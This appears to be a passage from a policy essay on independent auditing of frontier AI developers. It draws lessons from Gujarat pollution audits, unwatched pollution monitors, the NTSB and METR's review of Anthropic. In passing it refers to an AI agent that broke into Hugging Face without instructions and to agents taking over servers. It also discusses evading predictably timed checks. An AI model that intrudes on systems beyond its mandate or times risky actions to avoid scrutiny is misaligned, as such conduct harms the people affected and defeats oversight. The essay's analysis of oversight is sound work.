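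Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants still under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect to be checked. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they showed compliance without attracting attention. About 29% of audit readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant within the limit.

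The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they also reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, a modest difference compared with the normal spread of readings. The dirtiest plants had made most of the reductions.

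Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. They argued that the parts support one another. A higher fee does little good if a plant can still bribe the auditor and no one checks the auditor's work, and re-checks work less well if auditors can win business with a reputation for leniency. The full package did not end false reporting. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

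### What would work for AI

Central payment would be easy to copy. A law could charge every frontier developer a fee and let a public body choose and pay the auditors. This would remove the conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had. Boeing employees who certified their own employer's planes had a stronger form of the same conflict.

Re-checks would also work well for AI, because a second team can reread the same logs. If that team re-examines a random 20% of an audit's findings, its chance of catching at least one of *k* false findings is about 1 − 0.8^*k*, or 20% for one, 67% for five and 89% for ten. Random re-checks are therefore likely to catch an auditor who habitually softens bad news but likely to miss a single large lie, so a second team should always review the findings on the most serious incidents.

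Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder in AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers and not many more organizations able to evaluate them, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If only three evaluators are qualified and one of them has recently lost staff to the developer, a lottery offers little protection. A public body could still choose the evaluator and take such ties into account.

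It is also much easier to measure smoke than the risk from an AI model. In Gujarat, the auditors and the engineers used the same methods and compared their readings with the same legal limit. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and took part in the investigation at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardized claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. Her objection applies mainly to predictions about future danger. Investigators can often use logs to establish what has already happened, such as whether an agent entered another company's server, when an alert went off and what staff did next.

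Honest audits in Gujarat also mattered because the board was willing to act on what they found. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. An honest AI auditor may have little effect if it reports to an agency without comparable powers.

### Checks that nobody expects

Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their ordinary audits in advance. In the United States, people can act on similar knowledge about air pollution monitoring. Some monitors run every day, but others run once every three, six or 12 days on a predictable schedule (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2025).

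Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure air quality near monitors that ran every sixth day. The air was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off. The average difference was small, at 1.6% according to Law in Action's *When the Cat's Away the Mice Pollute*, but polluters cut emissions most during high-pollution periods, when their city was most likely to break the federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

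A government that runs its own monitors can also turn them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) found evidence that some local governments skip monitoring when they expect bad air.

A developer that knew auditors would examine the first week of each quarter could run its riskiest tests in the second week. Auditors can prevent this by choosing past dates at random and asking for the complete logs from those dates. Pollution inspectors cannot do the same, because they cannot sample smoke that has already dispersed. But the method depends on developers keeping continuous logs that their staff cannot edit, and auditors should report any gap in the logs as a finding.

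### What officials can already demand

The European Commission's AI Office has the widest powers over frontier developers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, and to fine it for refusing or for giving incomplete or misleading answers. The office can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to establish whether the company is obeying the AI Act, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. In either case it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

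The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention unannounced visits to a company's offices, so the AI Office still depends on the developer to produce its own records. An incident also does not automatically lead to an outside investigation. GovAI wants lawmakers to require one after a serious incident or near miss. It also says somebody should check afterwards whether the developer has made the repairs it promised.

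No federal law gives an American agency a similar power to examine a frontier model, so officials have to use powers that legislators wrote for other purposes.

| Body | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to a model | No express power to search offices; disputed reach over unreleased models |
| State attorneys general | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony, often before filing a lawsuit | The demand must relate to a possible breach of a law they enforce |
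| Federal Trade Commission | Documents, testimony and special reports from a whole industry | Its job is consumer protection and competition, not accident investigation |
| Congress | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Enforcement against a company that resists can take years |
| Commerce Department's AI testing center | Nothing on its own authority | It tests models under agreements with developers |

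State attorneys general have been the most active since the attack on Hugging Face. Their demands are powerful because anyone who lies under oath in response risks prosecution. But a company can ask a court to narrow or block a demand, and few state offices employ people who can interpret thousands of agent transcripts.

Federal prosecutors can obtain a search warrant if they have good reason to believe that a crime occurred. This power is limited because the main federal hacking law generally requires someone to have gained access intentionally. If an AI agent broke in without instructions, there may be no person who had that intent, even if there is a clear victim.

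A president can also create a reporting duty by executive order, but the next president can remove it. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### METR's review of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR compare one of Anthropic's self-reports, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, with the internal evidence behind it. The speed of that research matters for oversight because the faster a company's models improve, the less time outsiders have to examine each one before the next is in use.

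METR's staff worked on the review from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They saw test scores for Anthropic's unreleased models but did not ask to run the models themselves.

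In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

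Anthropic's public wording may have been literally true, but it understated the pace, and people who read only the public version could not have known how close the company was to its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

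METR also estimated for itself that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The benchmark evidence gave 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analyzing it gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also relied on further evidence that most readers will never see. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

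Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, particularly to anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see which evidence was withheld, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

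Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. During this period of close contact, Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team. The employee declined, and a colleague without the same conflict reviewed that person's work. METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

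Even so, METR appears willing to criticize the companies it reviews. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's previous risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's claim of very low risk. It found, among other problems, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. Outside reviews can also be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

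Some of the secrecy in the November review could be justified, but Anthropic should not have been the only judge of it. A public authority could receive the full version, keep it confidential and decide disputes over redactions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the review but endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would give elected officials the evidence, though a congressional committee may be less careful with secrets than a specialist agency.

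### How accident investigators work

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate accidents without being invited. Federal law makes it responsible for investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States, and it also investigates selected accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. Because it is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it can criticize the FAA's rules and inspections as well as the airline or manufacturer.

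An airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage, recordings and records until investigators take charge. After a major crash, the board sends a team of specialists within hours. They take custody of the flight recorders and read them in the board's own laboratory in Washington. They can also enter the site, inspect company records and issue subpoenas.

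The board cannot employ an expert on every aircraft part, so it invites organizations such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union to join its investigations. These "parties" send technical staff to help gather facts under the board's direction, but they cannot send lawyers or insurers. The parties may suggest conclusions, but the board's own staff analyze the evidence and its members vote on the probable cause.

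These rules applied to Boeing in 2024, after a panel flew off one of its planes during an Alaska Airlines flight. In March, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told senators that Boeing had not supplied the names of the workers who might have handled the panel. Boeing then provided them. In June, the company gave reporters information about the investigation without permission, and the board cut off its access to investigative material. The board could impose this penalty without losing evidence because it already held the evidence.

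The investigators could not recover all the evidence. Boeing could find no record of the work on the panel, and the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, had recorded over the accident. An investigator with the same powers over AI companies would also lack evidence if a developer had never logged what its agents did.

The board looks for causes and recommends changes, but does not decide who was legally at fault. Federal law keeps its conclusions about probable cause out of lawsuits for damages, though people can use many of the facts its investigators gathered. This gives witnesses somewhat less reason to be defensive. But the FAA can still penalize a company, victims can still sue, and the FBI takes over if a crash looks like a deliberate crime.

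The board has already applied this method to an AI system. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, that Uber's software was not designed to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the company had a poor safety culture. When OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, the agreed terms did not cover this kind of question about management.

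The NTSB has weaknesses that an AI version could inherit. Parties to an investigation often expect lawsuits, and a RAND review in the late 1990s warned that this could affect their cooperation. Final reports commonly take a year or more, by which time a developer may have replaced the model involved. The board reduces this problem by publishing early facts within weeks and issuing urgent recommendations before the investigation ends. Its independence also depends on the White House. President Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended.

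Investigators of AI incidents would need the power to secure logs from cloud providers and victims as well as from the developer, because agents can act through several companies' computers. They would also need the power to require the developer to keep an exact copy of the model and allow tests on it, since they may have to rerun the model many times to learn why it misbehaved.

### Five questions to ask about an investigation

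Officials can learn a lot about the reliability of an "independent" report on an AI company from the terms under which it was produced. The table compares those terms for the NTSB, METR's November review and the reformed audits in Gujarat.

| Question | NTSB | METR at Anthropic | Reformed audits in Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the investigator? | The law gives the board the job | Anthropic agreed to let METR in | Researchers assigned auditors at random |
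| Who pays? | Taxpayers | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models | A central fund |
| Who sets the scope? | The board | METR and Anthropic by agreement, with one check dropped by Anthropic | The state's audit rules |
| Who holds the records? | The board takes custody of key evidence | Anthropic, which could decline requests | Auditors took their own samples |
| Who controls publication? | The board | METR wrote the conclusions, and Anthropic could redact | Auditors sent results to the regulator and the plant |

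For AI evaluators, depending on companies for access may matter more than depending on them for money, though money gets the most attention. METR is funded by donations and took no fee from Anthropic, which is much better than Gujarat's old system. But Anthropic still decided what METR could see and publish. An evaluator that wants to keep working has to stay on good terms with the few companies that can grant it access, which donors cannot provide.

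Control of the records matters most. Investigators who hold a complete copy can widen the investigation later if its scope was too narrow, or give the evidence to someone else. When only the company has the records, even a fully independent team can examine only those it thinks to request and the company agrees to provide.

The same questions apply to short evaluations before a release. On September 1, METR (2026) summarized its unpaid assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all of this at the top of the page, so readers can see that the result is an informed second opinion on the company's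 data rather than an inspection.

### Auditors inside the labs

Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment in September 2026, when its chief executive called for slower AI development. It also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. The following month it began to put evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team that would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings.

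Embedded auditors could observe what happens on a developer's own computers, which is the largest gap in what the independent channels cover. An auditor who is in the building every week might hear about an alert that staff had dismissed, or notice that two teams had each seen part of the same problem. An investigator who arrives after an accident has to reconstruct these events from logs and people's memories.

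Companies reasonably worry that auditors will leak their secrets or that hackers will steal them from the auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes it lost no sensitive information. If auditors work on the company's equipment, they need to store less material elsewhere, but the company may be able to see which files they open. Auditors therefore need a private way to take notes and contact a regulator, even if the most sensitive data stays on site.

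Outside audits would cost little by this industry's standards. METR's 11-week review took about 27 person-weeks. Doing such a review twice a year at each of five developers would take about 275 person-weeks, or roughly six people working full time. Keeping six auditors permanently at each developer would take 30 people. These figures leave out computing costs and support staff, but frontier developers could easily pay for those too through a levy.

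Finding 30 suitable people would be harder than paying them. They need to understand frontier models well enough to know when an explanation is wrong, and the companies under review want to hire the same people. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Public salaries would have to be unusually high, and a rule against joining a developer for a year or two after auditing it would make recruitment even harder. The rule is probably still worth having, because an auditor who hopes for a job at the company has a strong reason to avoid offending it.

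Even without a job offer, auditors who spend every day with a company's staff may start to see problems as the staff do. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. In 2014 ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to examine Goldman Sachs. In some, her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed rejected her account of its supervision. Rotating auditors can help, but it is not enough. Gujarat already limited each audit firm to three years at a plant when the false readings were common.

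A company can also win over an auditor by giving it other business. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study of pollution control in China, examined private firms assigned to run cities' air monitoring stations. The cities did not choose these firms, but some signed other contracts with them, and air pollution dropped around the time of signing. The new assignments led to more of these contracts only where officials were young enough to be promoted.

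Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic has brought in SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so the relationship needs particular care. A strict rule would bar an auditor from selling other services to a developer it audits or selling that developer's products.

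Embedding auditors is worth expanding despite these problems, but a voluntary program gives the government little assurance because Anthropic can end it and other developers don't have to copy it. A law could let a public authority appoint the auditors and receive their reports without the developer's consent. If the auditors saw an agent take over an internal server, they would then have to notify the authority, even if the company had decided the event was not reportable.
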